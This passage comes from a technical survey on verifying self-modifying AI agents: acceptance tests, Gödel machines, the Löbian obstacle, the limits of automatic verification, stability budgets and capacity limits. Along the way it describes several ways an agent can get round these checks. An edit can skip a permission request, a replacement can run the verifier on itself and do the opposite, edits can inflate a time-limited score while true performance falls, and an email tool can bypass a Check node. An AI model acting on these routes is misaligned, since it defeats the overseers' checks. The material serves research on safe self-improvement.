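The experiments suggest that this caution is worthwhile. Replacing the test with a rule that accepted a skill after five successes lowered the average score on the six benchmarks that supplied the training tasks by 5.17 points. Removing skills lowered it by 5.27 points, so the simpler rule lost almost all the benefit of having them. On three of the six benchmarks, the agent scored lower with the simpler rule than with no skills.

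Requiring more successes did not help, and any number from 1 to 10 gave nearly the same result. This makes sense because a success count doesn't show how the agent would have done without the skill. If an agent solves 80% of its tasks and a bad skill cuts that to 75%, the agent will still reach five successes with the skill in about seven attempts.

### How far the error budget can be trusted

The budget limits the chance of any false verdict in the whole run to 5%, provided that each *p*-value is valid. *EvoSteer* gives two examples in which a *p*-value would be invalid. If one hidden coin toss settles eight pairs at once, all eight will agree and *p* will be 0.0039, so the first look will always produce a false verdict. Eight near-copies of one problem could have nearly the same effect.

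The other example is choosing a skill for its good results and then counting those same results as evidence that it works. With 100 useless skills and eight decisive pairs for each, there is a 32% chance that at least one will win all eight. The evidence should therefore come from runs made after the skill is chosen.

The paper's full guarantee also requires the looks to be scheduled in advance. In practice, the system looks again whenever new wins or losses come in, so the guarantee holds only if the *p*-values remain valid under that procedure. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) raises a broader doubt about error budgets for self-editing agents. The agent proposes its own edits, which may exploit any slack in the test, and each accepted edit changes the conditions under which the next one is tested. It is still an open question whether the error limit holds under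 both effects.

A shared budget also makes it harder to accept good edits late in a long run. ZayxShawn instead holds every edit to the same threshold. The test works like a series of bets that starts with a stake of 1. Each win multiplies the stake by 1.5, each loss halves it, and the program accepts the edit if the stake reaches 20. An edit that doesn't help has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. Eight straight wins are enough at any point in the run, but a run that tries 100 useless edits could accept about five of them.

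In an experiment with one large improvement among poor edits, this betting test accepted only the improvement. The simpler rule of keeping any edit that raised the score accepted about three edits per run, of which 30% to 42% did not help. When the improvement was smaller, the betting test gained 14 points and the simpler rule gained 18. ZayxShawn also tried a correction across the whole run, different from EvoSteer's, and found that it sometimes missed the real improvement. A limit on the whole run therefore seems best when one bad edit could do serious harm, and a limit per edit when a few useless edits would do little harm.

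### Luck, delay and hidden harm

The success-story algorithm keeps or undoes an edit on much less evidence than the sign test requires. In the worked case, it undid B because the agent earned 15 in the 100 steps after the edit, down from 20 in the 100 steps before. If rewards arrive one at a time and at random, a drop at least that large would happen about a quarter of the time even if B had no effect.

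The algorithm partly makes up for this by repeatedly testing surviving edits, but an edit it wrongly undoes is lost until the agent happens to find it again. The algorithm's great advantage is that it needs no second run, which matters for a robot on a long mission that can't repeat the same week. EvoSteer, by contrast, can restart a benchmark task as often as its budget allows.

The success-story algorithm is also better at catching delayed effects, because it counts all the reward since an edit, including reward from later tasks. EvoSteer's paired runs end with the task, so they would miss a skill that used up something a later task needed. EvoSteer also sets up these pairs for new candidates but not for skills it has already promoted, so it might not notice when a promoted skill stops helping.

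Because the success-story algorithm counts all reward after an edit, it also credits edits that make later ones better. An edit that improves how the agent learns, for example, may bring in little reward itself but improve the next ten edits. However, a useless edit can also get credit for the edits that follow it. Suppose an agent has earned 10 by time 100, makes an edit that does nothing, and happens to earn 11 in the next 100 steps. The edit just passes, because the reward rate since the edit is 0.11 per step, against 0.105 for the whole life. If a good edit then brings in 20 over the next 100 steps, the rate since the useless edit rises to 0.155, against 0.137 for the whole life, so the useless edit now passes by a wider margin.

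The sign test can't make this mistake, because the two runs in a pair differ only in the new skill. But it may also miss a skill that helps only once another exists. Such a skill would mostly produce ties, so the system would keep waiting. That could delay other skills, since each type of task can have only one candidate at a time.

Neither test can detect a harm that doesn't affect the score. If an edit makes an agent faster by skipping a request for permission, both will tend to favour it. The sign test also misses some changes in the score, because it counts any score of at least 0.5 as a success. A skill that lowered a score from 0.95 to 0.55 would produce a tie. EvoSteer leaves out pairs with side effects instead of counting them as losses, so it could promote a skill that caused side effects in some runs if the skill did well enough in the others.

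Average scores can hide harm too, when gains on some tasks cover up losses on others. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, propose a test with two conditions. An edit must bring a large enough gain on tasks the agent was failing, and it must not change the results much on tasks the agent was already handling. If *Z* is the share of attempts that fail, λ the smallest acceptable contribution from failed tasks and δ the largest acceptable average change on the others, the edit is sure to help overall when

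$$\lambda > (1 - Z)\,\delta$$

Suppose an agent fails 30% of the time and δ is 0.05. The edit could then lower the overall success rate by at most 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.035, through worse results on the tasks that were going well. If it raises success on the failed tasks by 20 percentage points, it adds 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06, so the overall gain is at least 0.025. The test also has to allow for measurement error.

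This rule stops working as the agent gets better, because there are fewer failures left to fix while the allowance for losses grows slightly. On tasks marked pass or fail, with the same δ and a total measurement error of 0.02, it can't approve any edit once the agent fails less than about 6.7% of the time. Cai and colleagues offer another rule that measures each edit's actual losses and can approve edits at lower failure rates, though it needs more testing to confirm gains as they shrink.

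A designer can add separate scores for known dangers, such as actions taken without permission. But a test based on results can only be applied after the agent has acted under the edit. If an edit leads an agent to delete a customer's files, restoring the old controller from the stack won't recover them.

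## Proving that an edit is safe before making it

An agent could avoid losses like the deleted files by making only edits it had proved safe. A proof works from the agent's code and from assumptions about the world, so it can cover situations the agent has never met.

The most ambitious design of this kind is the Gödel machine. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes it as a problem solver that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

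### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be an ordinary reinforcement-learning method. The other, the proof searcher, looks for an edit and a proof that the edit is worth making. An edit may rewrite both programs, so little is fixed except the hardware, its clock and the incoming data.

Every proof starts from axioms, which the designers supply:

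- **Hardware axioms** describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory.
- **Reward axioms** define which inputs count as reward and what each computation or action costs.
- **Environment axioms** state what the designers know about how the world reacts.
- **Standard axioms** cover arithmetic, probability and the handling of text.
- **Initial-state axioms** describe the machine's own starting code.
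- **Utility axioms** define what the machine should maximise, such as expected total reward over the rest of its life.

The machine can contain a full description of its own code without circularity, just as some programs can print their own text. The searcher builds proofs from a short list of instructions that can add only axioms, valid inferences and checked observations of the machine's memory. It stops when it reaches a "target theorem" of the form

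$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (b = 1),\ Env(t_1)] > u[s(t_1) \oplus (b = 0),\ Env(t_1)]$$

Here *s* is the state of the machine, *Env* is the state of the environment and *u* is the expected utility from time *t*₁ onwards. The symbol ⊕ means "with this bit set as shown". Setting the bit *b* to 1 starts the edit, and leaving it at 0 lets the search continue. The theorem therefore states that starting the edit now has higher expected utility than continuing to search.

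Suppose an edit would be worth an expected 80 points over the rest of the machine's life. If continuing without it is worth 70, the edit is worthwhile. But if the machine would probably find a better edit soon, continuing might be worth 85. The target theorem would then be false, and a machine with true axioms could not prove it, so the machine doesn't simply make the first improvement it finds.

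Schmidhuber calls a switch that passes this test globally optimal, in a limited sense. The switch beats everything the machine would otherwise have done, including every edit its present searcher would have found later, but it might not beat an edit that the searcher would never have found. The machine makes this comparison using its current utility function, even for an edit that would change that function.

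The machine does not always need exact utilities. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth the time the change takes. Schmidhuber also describes a looser version that replaces ">" with "≥", so the machine makes an edit as soon as it can prove that the edit does not lower utility.

### Why no full version is in practical use

The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be wrong about the world. If one axiom were that the agent can always recover deleted files, the machine could correctly derive that deleting a customer's files is harmless. For a language-model agent, the designers would need axioms about what users will ask and which answers will help them. They would also need a way to prove how a model with billions of weights responds to a reworded prompt.

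The search is also extremely slow at first. The initial searcher uses a form of Levin search, described earlier, to try short programs that write proofs. If there are *K* possible instructions, finding a program of *l* instructions takes roughly *K*ˡ times as long as running it. With 50 possible instructions and a ten-instruction program, that factor is about 10¹⁷, so a program that runs for a millisecond would take millions of years to find.

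A Gödel machine could speed up its own proof searcher, but only after finding a proof that the change was worthwhile. Designers could help by supplying useful theorems from the start. Schmidhuber's *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* (2005) left open which theorems to supply. The Darwin Gödel Machine replaced the proofs with benchmark tests.

### Trusting a successor

Even with unlimited time, an agent that relies on proofs has trouble approving a new version of itself. The new version will also rely on proofs to make decisions, so the agent has to show that those proofs are trustworthy. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The most straightforward formal version of such an agent failed because of a theorem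 Martin Löb published in 1955.

Löb's theorem applies to any formal system *T* that can handle ordinary arithmetic. If *T* can prove "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true", then *T* can prove *S* itself. Only a system that can already prove a statement can therefore prove that its own proofs of that statement are reliable. A system that could prove this for every statement could prove everything, including 0 = 1.

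Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, worked through the problem with a simple agent. It has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and an untrusted component that suggests alternatives. The agent follows a suggestion only if it comes with a proof in *T* that the expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. Suppose the suggestion is to install a new version with the same design. The agent would like to reason as follows:

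1. The new version's fallback is at least as good as the old one.
2. The new version's code shows that it will either take its fallback or take an action that it has proved to be at least as good.
3. Whatever the new version proves is true, so it will do at least as well as the old fallback.

The third step needs the assumption

$$T \vdash \forall a:\ \Box_{T'}\,\varphi(a) \rightarrow \varphi(a)$$

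where φ(*a*) means that action *a* is at least as good as the new fallback, □ means "is provable in the new version's system *T′*", and ⊢ means "proves". If both versions use the same system, Löb's theorem turns this assumption into a proof of φ(*a*) for every action. The agent would conclude that its new fallback is the worst action available. Without the assumption, it cannot approve even an obviously safe copy of itself. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle.

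The agent has to rely on trust because it cannot predict each action of a smarter successor and check them one by one. An agent that could do so would already be as smart as its successor. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, use the term "Vingean reflection" for reasoning reliably about agents more intelligent than oneself. In a later paper, which their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), announced in *New report* (2015), they argue that such reasoning has to be abstract and that the usual model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, does not capture this. They chose formal proof as the best model available, but conceded that real agents are unlikely to rely on it entirely.

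Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle affects Gödel machines too, because a machine that makes no edit in effect replaces itself with an identical one. The machine cannot prove that its own system is consistent. If the system is inconsistent, it can prove anything, so the unedited machine might happen to choose the best possible policy. The machine therefore cannot prove that an edit is strictly better than making none.

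This argument shouldn't apply to some edits. Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine that could earn the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever but is still in a long set-up phase that earns nothing. Any delay loses reward, whatever the machine might prove later, so it can justify pressing the lever without trusting its future proofs.

### The button that nobody presses

Simply giving the agent the missing trust creates a different failure. Suppose its only goal is to have a button pressed at some point, no matter when. The agent reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or prove that a later version will. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses the button.

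An agent that cannot trust its successor presses the button at once, so the Löbian obstacle protects against this "procrastination paradox". A good solution has to keep that protection. According to Fallenstein and Soares, replacing proofs with probabilities is not enough, because one such system fell into almost the same paradox. Limits on computing power don't automatically remove the obstacle either, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) develops a version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited resources.

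Researchers have found three partial ways round the obstacle, each with a cost:

- **Use a weaker system each time.** Start with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and call it *T*₀. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the assumption that everything *T*₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent using *T*₇ can trust a successor using *T*₆, but after seven edits it reaches *T*₀ and has to stop.
- **Trust only certain statements.** Fallenstein constructed an endless series of sound systems in which each one trusts the next about claims that a computer can check at every moment, such as "the AI has not destroyed the world by time *t*". This allows unlimited edits. It does not cover "someone will eventually press the button", because no check at a particular time could prove that false.
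- **Assume more mathematics.** Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented the principle "if provable, then true" in a proof checker called HOL4. They had to assume the existence of an extremely large infinite set, and the same assumption cannot justify a second round of trust. For systems that replace themselves repeatedly, they assumed an infinite hierarchy of such sets and used a technique called model polymorphism. According to *Vingean Reflection*, an online discussion of open problems, this technique also avoids the procrastination paradox.

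### What no automatic test can decide

The Löbian obstacle concerns an agent's proofs about its successors, but in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a limit that applies to any fully automatic acceptance test, whether or not it uses proofs. The test *V* receives the code of a current agent *p* and a proposed replacement *q*, and must always return a verdict. It is sound if it never accepts a *q* that isn't better than *p*, and complete if it never rejects one that is. They show that no test can be both sound and complete for all programs.

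The proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. Let *p* be a program that outputs 0, so that it scores 0. Now construct a replacement *q* that runs the test on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

$$q(0) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } V(p,q) = 1 \text{ (accept)} \\ 1 & \text{if } V(p,q) = 0 \text{ (reject)} \end{cases}$$

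If the test accepts *q*, then *q* scores 0 and is no improvement, so the test is unsound. If the test rejects *q*, then *q* scores 1 and is an improvement, so the test is incomplete.

Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result, allows the definition of *q* to refer to *q* itself. For any mechanical procedure *f* that turns one program's code into another's, there is a program *q* that behaves exactly like *f*(*q*). Here *f* takes the code of any program *e* and writes a new program that runs *V*(*p*, *e*) and outputs the opposite of the verdict. In the research agent, *q* could be a version whose Solve node runs the acceptance test on the agent's own code and answers badly if the code passes.

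The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does and can take two values, one better than the other. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this part is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which rules out a general method for deciding non-trivial facts about what programs do. They also show that no method is guaranteed to find even one improvement in every list of proposals that contains one, even with access to the code that generates the list. A test that may err up to a third of the time fails too. Hiding the test from the agent makes *q* harder to construct, but *q* still exists.

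These worst-case results don't show that ordinary edits are hard to judge. Soundness or completeness is easy to achieve alone, since a test that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Requiring a proof is a more useful way to get soundness, but such a test will miss infinitely many real improvements. Proving that *q* is better than *p* requires proving that *p* fails, and if *p* fails by running forever, there may be no proof of that.

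Time limits remove the contradiction. If the test runs each candidate for at most *T* steps, considers a fixed number of candidates and limits the time for generating each one, it can try them all and return the first that scores higher within the limit. A candidate that ran this whole test inside itself would need more than *T* steps, so it would run out of time and score 0. Schmidhuber gave a similar reply to Rice's theorem in 2003, pointing out that a real machine has to deal with only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

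The guarantee then covers only the score within the time limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of edits that raise that score while lowering the true score. With ten tasks, the first agent solves all ten, but too slowly to count. Each edit makes the agent fast on one task and breaks another. After five edits, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5 and the true score has fallen from 10 to 5. This happens without any self-reference or attempt to fool the test. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

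### A rule that survives every allowed edit

It can be much easier to prove that an edit preserves one safety rule than to prove that it improves the agent. Suppose the designers want the research agent never to release an answer that has not passed Check. They add a Release node, which sends answers to the user, and require two conditions:

1. No node except Check has an edge to Release.
2. Check and Release keep their original code and instructions.

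The designers also verify once that Check's original code forwards a draft to Release only after passing that exact draft. They then limit the agent to five kinds of edit:

| Edit | When the rules forbid it | Why the conditions survive |
|---|---|---|
| Add a node | Never | A new node starts with no edges |
| Add an edge | If it leads to Release | No new node can reach Release directly |
| Remove an edge | Never | Removing an edge cannot create a route |
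| Remove a node | If it is Check or Release | Both stay in place |
| Rewrite a node | If it is Check or Release | Both keep their code and instructions |

The conditions hold at the start and no allowed edit can break them, so by induction they hold for every controller in the reachable set. An agent that can add nodes could build an unlimited number of graphs, so no computer could inspect them one by one, but the five cases cover them all.

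This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the rules can be checked from the form of the graph alone, without predicting what Solve will do. As a result, they forbid some harmless edits, such as adding an edge from Solve to Release that the agent would never use. They also allow useless edits, including one that cuts Check off from Release and stops all answers, so performance tests are still necessary to catch those.

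The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise either, since the designers wrote the proof and the agent never has to show that a successor's reasoning is sound. But the proof applies only while the edit rules stay in the fixed core. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that changes to the improvement mechanism may invalidate earlier verification.

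Designers who find fixed rules too restrictive could instead require a proof for each edit. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) demonstrates this with an interpreter (a program that runs other programs) whose own rules can be edited. One edit lets a number act as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The system accepts this edit because the proof checker Lean confirms that it extends the original behaviour without changing it. The system rejects an edit that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists. The acceptance rule can also be edited, but only through a similar check one level up.

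In such a system, a language model could write both the edit and the proof, and people would need to trust only the proof checker. Experts used to spend years writing proofs about software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI systems can now do much of this work, so such proofs take far less expert time.

Now that proofs are easier to produce, requiring one for every edit to an agent's code is more realistic, but people still have to choose the right property to prove. A proof that every answer passes Check does not show that the language model inside Check can recognise a wrong answer. The rule about Release also works only if the agent has no other way to reach the user. If Solve had an email tool, it could send the user an unchecked draft, and every condition in the proof would still hold.

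## Predicting behaviour while the controller keeps changing

A proof that every answer passes Check does not cover most of the research agent's behaviour. Its users may also want to know how well it will work next month, after it has edited itself a hundred times. The agent's reachable set is far too large to test in full, and there is no general method for predicting a program's behaviour from its code.

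Narrower predictions are still possible. An agent will keep settling after disturbances if its changes don't come too fast. What it learns from past cases will hold for new ones if its edits don't make it too flexible. Its improvements must eventually shrink if no edit makes better edits possible. Each prediction depends on assumptions that language-model agents may not meet.

### Speed limits on change

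Control theory is the mathematics of systems that use feedback to adjust what they do, such as thermostats and autopilots. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) apply it to agents that change themselves while they run. They distinguish five levels of authority, shown here with examples from the research agent.

| Level | What the agent may change while running | Example |
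|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Always runs Search, Solve and Check in that order |
| 2 | Its memory and numerical settings | Adjusts how many search results Solve reads |
| 3 | Its choice among ready-made strategies and tools | Switches between a quick search and a thorough one |
| 4 | How its parts connect | Adds the edge from Check to Solve |
| 5 | Its goals and overall design | Starts to value speed above accuracy |

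Each level includes the powers of the levels below it. Structural edits begin at level 4, and level 5 includes the changes of criterion that Koch places in the evaluative regime.

A system is stable if it returns to its target after a disturbance. Suppose a self-driving car has drifted from the centre of its lane. It has two steering strategies. Either would bring it back, but each may swing wide at first. If the car switches between them too often, it may keep swinging wide and never reach the centre.

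To rule this out, Eslami and Yu use a number *V* that measures the distance from the target and equals zero at the target. If the agent changes nothing about itself, *V* shrinks at a rate of at least γ per second. This rate is the agent's safety margin, and every kind of change uses some of it. The system is sure to settle if

$$\gamma > L_{\theta}\rho + L_{d}\eta + \beta\bar{\tau} + \frac{\ln \nu_{\sigma}}{T_{\sigma}} + \frac{\ln \nu_{c}}{T_{c}}$$

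The terms on the right make up what the paper calls a stability budget:

- **Adaptation:** ρ is the fastest rate at which the agent adjusts its settings, and *L*_θ converts that rate into lost margin.
- **Redesign:** η is the fastest rate at which its goals and other design choices drift, and *L*_d converts that rate in the same way.
- **Delay:** τ̄ is the longest total delay from reasoning, tool calls and other steps, and β is the margin lost per second of delay.
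- **Switching:** *T*_σ is the average time between changes of strategy, and ν_σ is the largest factor by which one change can multiply *V*.
- **Rewiring:** *T*_c and ν_c are the same two quantities for changes to the connections.

The logarithms appear because *V* shrinks exponentially. After a switch that multiplies *V* by ν, *V* takes (ln ν)/γ seconds to return to its value before the switch.

Eslami and Yu tried this on a simulated system with two variables and two strategies, using estimates of γ = 0.609 and ν = 2.2. With no adaptation or delay, the average time between switches has to exceed (ln 2.2)/0.609, or about 1.3 seconds. If adaptation uses half the margin, the minimum doubles to about 2.6 seconds. An agent that tunes itself quickly therefore has to switch less often, even if every switch looks like an improvement at the time.

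The paper's text puts the observed boundary near 1.2 seconds, which fits a cautious limit of 1.3. However, the caption of its stability map puts it at about 1.35, which would contradict the guarantee. The constants are rough in any case, because γ comes from the slower strategy alone and leaves out some delayed feedback that the simulated system contains. With that feedback included at zero delay, the slower strategy's decay rate drops to 0.10, and the same formula gives a minimum of nearly eight seconds between switches.

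Two further runs combined adaptation, delay and switching. Each switch also counted as a rewiring, so one term covers both.

| Use of the margin | Slow changes | Fast changes |
|---|---|---|
| Available margin, γ | 0.609 | 0.609 |
| Adaptation | 0.120 | 2.800 |
| Delay | 0.075 | 0.500 |
| Switching and rewiring | 0.197 | 1.971 |
| Left over | 0.217 | −4.662 |

The system settled in the first run and diverged in the second. Eslami and Yu conclude that the sign of the remainder is a reliable early warning of instability, but two such extreme cases can't establish that. The condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so an agent that exceeds its budget loses the guarantee and may still be stable.

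A designer can limit how often the agent switches strategies without a timer. The agent calculates a score comparing two strategies, switches to one when the score rises above *h*, and switches back only when it falls below −*h*. If the score can't change by more than *M* per second, at least 2*h*/*M* seconds must pass between switches. With *h* at 0.4 and *M* at 0.5, the gap is at least 1.6 seconds, which satisfies the 1.3-second limit but not the 2.6-second one.

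In a team, one sub-agent might tune settings while another rewires connections, and neither would know how much margin was left. Eslami and Yu suggest a shared budget or a supervisor that regulates all the changes together.

The budget is much harder to apply to a language-model agent. The research agent has no obvious *V*, because nobody has a formula for how far a half-finished answer is from a good one. A small change to a prompt can have a large effect on behaviour, so *L*_θ has no clear upper limit. Tests can show how large the effect has been so far, but the condition depends on the worst case. ν must also cover every strategy the agent might adopt, including those it hasn't written yet. Eslami and Yu avoid that problem by assuming that designers fix the available strategies and tools in advance. They also leave out misunderstandings of language and acknowledge that the constants may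 be difficult to bound for language models.

Even without the constants, a builder can use the budget as a rough guide. An agent should wait for the effects of one edit to appear before making another, and wait longer when its tools are slow.

### When better scores make learning unreliable

A stable agent can still draw wrong conclusions from its experience. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study agents that make an edit only after proving that it immediately raises their utility. Because an agent calculates this utility from the limited evidence it has so far, it can make a series of edits that each provably raise its utility but together destroy its ability to learn reliably. The paper calls this the utility-learning tension.

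The trouble comes from flexibility. Suppose an agent learns from ten labelled examples to sort numbers into two groups, using the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 changes sign once, so it can only separate small numbers from large ones. A polynomial of degree 9 can change sign nine times, so it can match any labels on the ten examples, even random ones. A perfect score on those examples is then no evidence that the agent will sort the eleventh number correctly. But raising the degree never makes the best available fit worse, so an agent that looks only at fit has no reason to stay with a simpler rule.

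Capacity measures this flexibility. The standard version, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree *d* on a line, it is *d* + 1. If the capacity is finite, theory gives a number of examples that is enough, with high probability, to find a rule nearly as good as the best in the family, whatever process produces the examples. If it is infinite, no number of examples is enough for every process.

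For a self-editing agent, the relevant family includes the rules available to every version that its editing policy could produce. Wang and colleagues prove that the agent keeps the guarantee if and only if

$$\mathrm{VC}\left(\bigcup_{H \in \mathcal{H}_{\mathrm{reach}}} H\right) \le K < \infty$$

where each *H* is the family of rules available to one reachable version, the union combines them all, and *K* is some fixed number.

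Limiting each version's capacity separately would not be enough. Suppose every version of Solve can only apply one fixed answer key. Each version has a capacity of zero, because it can't adapt to any example. But an agent that can choose among all possible answer keys after seeing the examples can match any labels.

The condition applies to any edit that gives the agent new rules, such as a new tool or a larger memory. Changing only how the agent searches a fixed family doesn't add capacity, and it can't repair a family whose capacity is infinite. Edits that take something away can also do damage. For example, an agent restricted to a fixed number of internal states can't reliably learn a cut-off between small and large whole numbers, although the family of such cut-offs has a capacity of only 1.

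The paper's proof of endless growth assumes that the agent can always find an edit that adds capacity without worsening the fit, and that its utility includes a bonus for capacity itself. The proof therefore doesn't show that ordinary agents will drift towards unlimited capacity. An agent that valued only fit might stop growing once it matched its examples.

To preserve the guarantee, Wang and colleagues propose an acceptance test called Two-Gate. The edited agent must stay within a fixed family whose capacity is at most *K*. The edit must also reduce the error rate on a separate set of validation examples by a clear margin:

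$$\hat{R}_V(h_{\text{new}}) \le \hat{R}_V(h_{\text{old}}) - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau)$$

Here *R̂*_V is the measured error rate, *h*_old and *h*_new are the agent's rules before and after the edit, and ε_V is a high-probability limit on the measurement error. Either measurement could be off by up to ε_V, so an edit that passes should lower the true error rate by at least τ. This also limits how many edits can pass. If the true error rate starts at 30%, the best rule in the family has an error rate of 10% and τ is 2 points, at most ten edits can pass.

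The limit on measurement error covers every rule in the family at once. The agent can therefore reuse its validation examples for any number of edits, without the shrinking error budget of EvoSteer's sign test. But it needs a lot of examples, because, up to a constant factor,

$$\varepsilon_V \approx \sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. Even if the constant is 1, *K* is only 10 and δ is 5%, reducing ε_V to 5 percentage points takes about 5,200 examples. With 60 examples, as in the SWE-bench Pro comparison described earlier, ε_V would be 47 points. An edit would then have to cut the error rate by at least 93 points to pass.

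Large neural networks often learn well from far less data than this worst-case theory requires, so learning may still succeed without the guarantee. An earlier version of the paper argues that the risk still builds up over hundreds of edits. In its experiment, an agent that kept adding capacity ended with a test loss of 0.409, compared with 0.350 for an agent with a capacity cap. This supports the argument in a simple setting but doesn't show how large the effect would be for language-model agents.

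The theory also assumes that the examples come independently from one unchanging source. The research agent could break that assumption by becoming so good that people start asking it harder questions. The gate, like other rules about edits, belongs in the fixed core.

### When improvements run out

An agent might meet both conditions and still improve by an unknown amount. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) ask in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* when an agent that keeps revising its own work will stop improving. Their answer, the Stationarity Dichotomy, depends on whether the set of edits the agent can make stays fixed or grows.

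The edits within reach are those the agent can make with its present tools. The reachable set, as defined earlier, also includes edits it could make later by building new tools. The edits within reach can therefore grow even though the reachable set stays the same.

If the edits within reach are fixed and impose a ceiling *B* on quality, the gains *g*_t from successive rounds satisfy

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} g_t \le B - Q_0$$

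where *Q*₀ is the starting quality. Suppose quality starts at 0.6 and the ceiling is 1. All future gains then add up to at most 0.4, so no more than four rounds can add 0.1 or more, and the gains must shrink towards zero. Gains can stay above some fixed size forever only if there is no ceiling, and that requires the edits within reach to keep growing. Growth isn't sufficient, though, because the gains can shrink even while new edits become available.

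This limits the total gain but not when it comes. An agent could gain nothing for 50 rounds and then gain 0.3 at once. On a benchmark scored from 0% to 100%, the gains must die out however the agent changes, because scores can't exceed 100%.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' main hypothesis is that an agent can make new edits possible by rewriting its scaffold, even if the model's weights stay frozen. In their example, a coding agent is held up by a test that fails unpredictably. The agent writes a script that isolates the test and keeps the script for later rounds, so it can check fixes it previously couldn't verify. They also assume that the frozen model sets a limit that no scaffold can exceed. If both are right, an agent with frozen weights will eventually stop improving, but its behaviour may not be steady before then.

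The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains with an unchanged model fit this hypothesis but don't prove it, because the starting agent might have solved many of the same tasks with more attempts.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also measured how quickly gains shrink in practice. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet four rounds each to fix 55 real software bugs. Haiku's share of tests passed rose by an average of 9.7 percentage points in the first revision, then by 3.6 and 3.3. Sonnet's rose by 15.6 points, then by 6.8 and 2.9. Part of this decline comes from the set-up, because solved tasks can't improve further and the unsolved ones are harder.

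Data from a software company show a similar pattern. In 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming, each saved batch of changes typically altered about 77% as much code as the one before. The figure was 86% in 9,395 sessions recorded before the company's programmers used AI tools. People also tend to make large changes first and polish later, so the levelling-off doesn't show that an AI agent has run out of edits it can reach.

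The paper describes an experiment that could decide the matter, but Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have not run it. It would keep one model fixed and give it four scaffolds in turn:

1. The agent has no tools.
2. It can run tests.
3. It can also search the code.
4. It can also write its own tools and keep them for later rounds.

Researchers would run every round on every task, even after a success, and record the gain from each round. They would also record coverage, the share of tasks that at least one of many attempts solves. If the hypothesis is right, coverage should level off with each of the first three scaffolds, but at a higher level when a new tool widens the range of tasks the agent can solve. The plateau should be able to rise during a run only with the fourth scaffold. If coverage is the same with all four, these scaffolds don't widen that range.

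Adding copies of the same model may not extend it much either. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues pooled 30 agents from the bug-fixing experiment, a majority vote would have failed on 23 of the 55 tasks. All the agents used models from one family, and they tended to fail on the same tasks. A Check node that runs on the same model as Solve could miss the errors that Solve makes.

### What to limit and what to measure again

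A builder can set some limits before the agent starts work. The fixed core can enforce a minimum time between edits, a maximum delay and a maximum number of accepted edits. It can also restrict the agent to ready-made tools. The agent could still rearrange these in unexpected ways, but it couldn't extend what it can do by writing new ones. These limits are useful even when nobody can calculate the constants in the stability budget or the agent's capacity.

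Other quantities can change with any edit, so the builder has to measure them again each time. A new strategy may slow the agent's recovery from mistakes, and a new tool may add delay. The builder also needs to retest the agent's accuracy on tasks that weren't used to choose the edit. If the edit adds a tool, a coverage test can show whether the agent now solves tasks it previously failed on every attempt.

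An edit might also make the agent harder to correct, even if its score doesn't drop. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) illustrates this with a small classifier. One version stopped training at a set limit, and the other continued until its training steps added up to 2.4 times as much. Their accuracy was almost the same (91.7% and 91.5%). But with the extra training, the gap between test loss and training loss grew from 0.030 to 0.058, and the improvement from a fixed set of corrections fell by about 12%. The reported uncertainty is larger than either of these last two changes, so the experiment doesn't confirm the concern.

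The test itself is still worth adopting. Wang and colleagues recommend giving an edited agent a fixed batch of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes. For example, a builder could tell the research agent to stop relying on retracted papers, then check whether the agent applies the rule to new questions as well as to the examples in the correction.

Measurements of the current agent cannot show which tool it will write next or what that tool will let it do. Even with a frozen model, a research agent whose accuracy has been flat for months could improve sharply after writing one useful script, and the same script could give it a new way to cause harm.

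## Whether the agent keeps its goals

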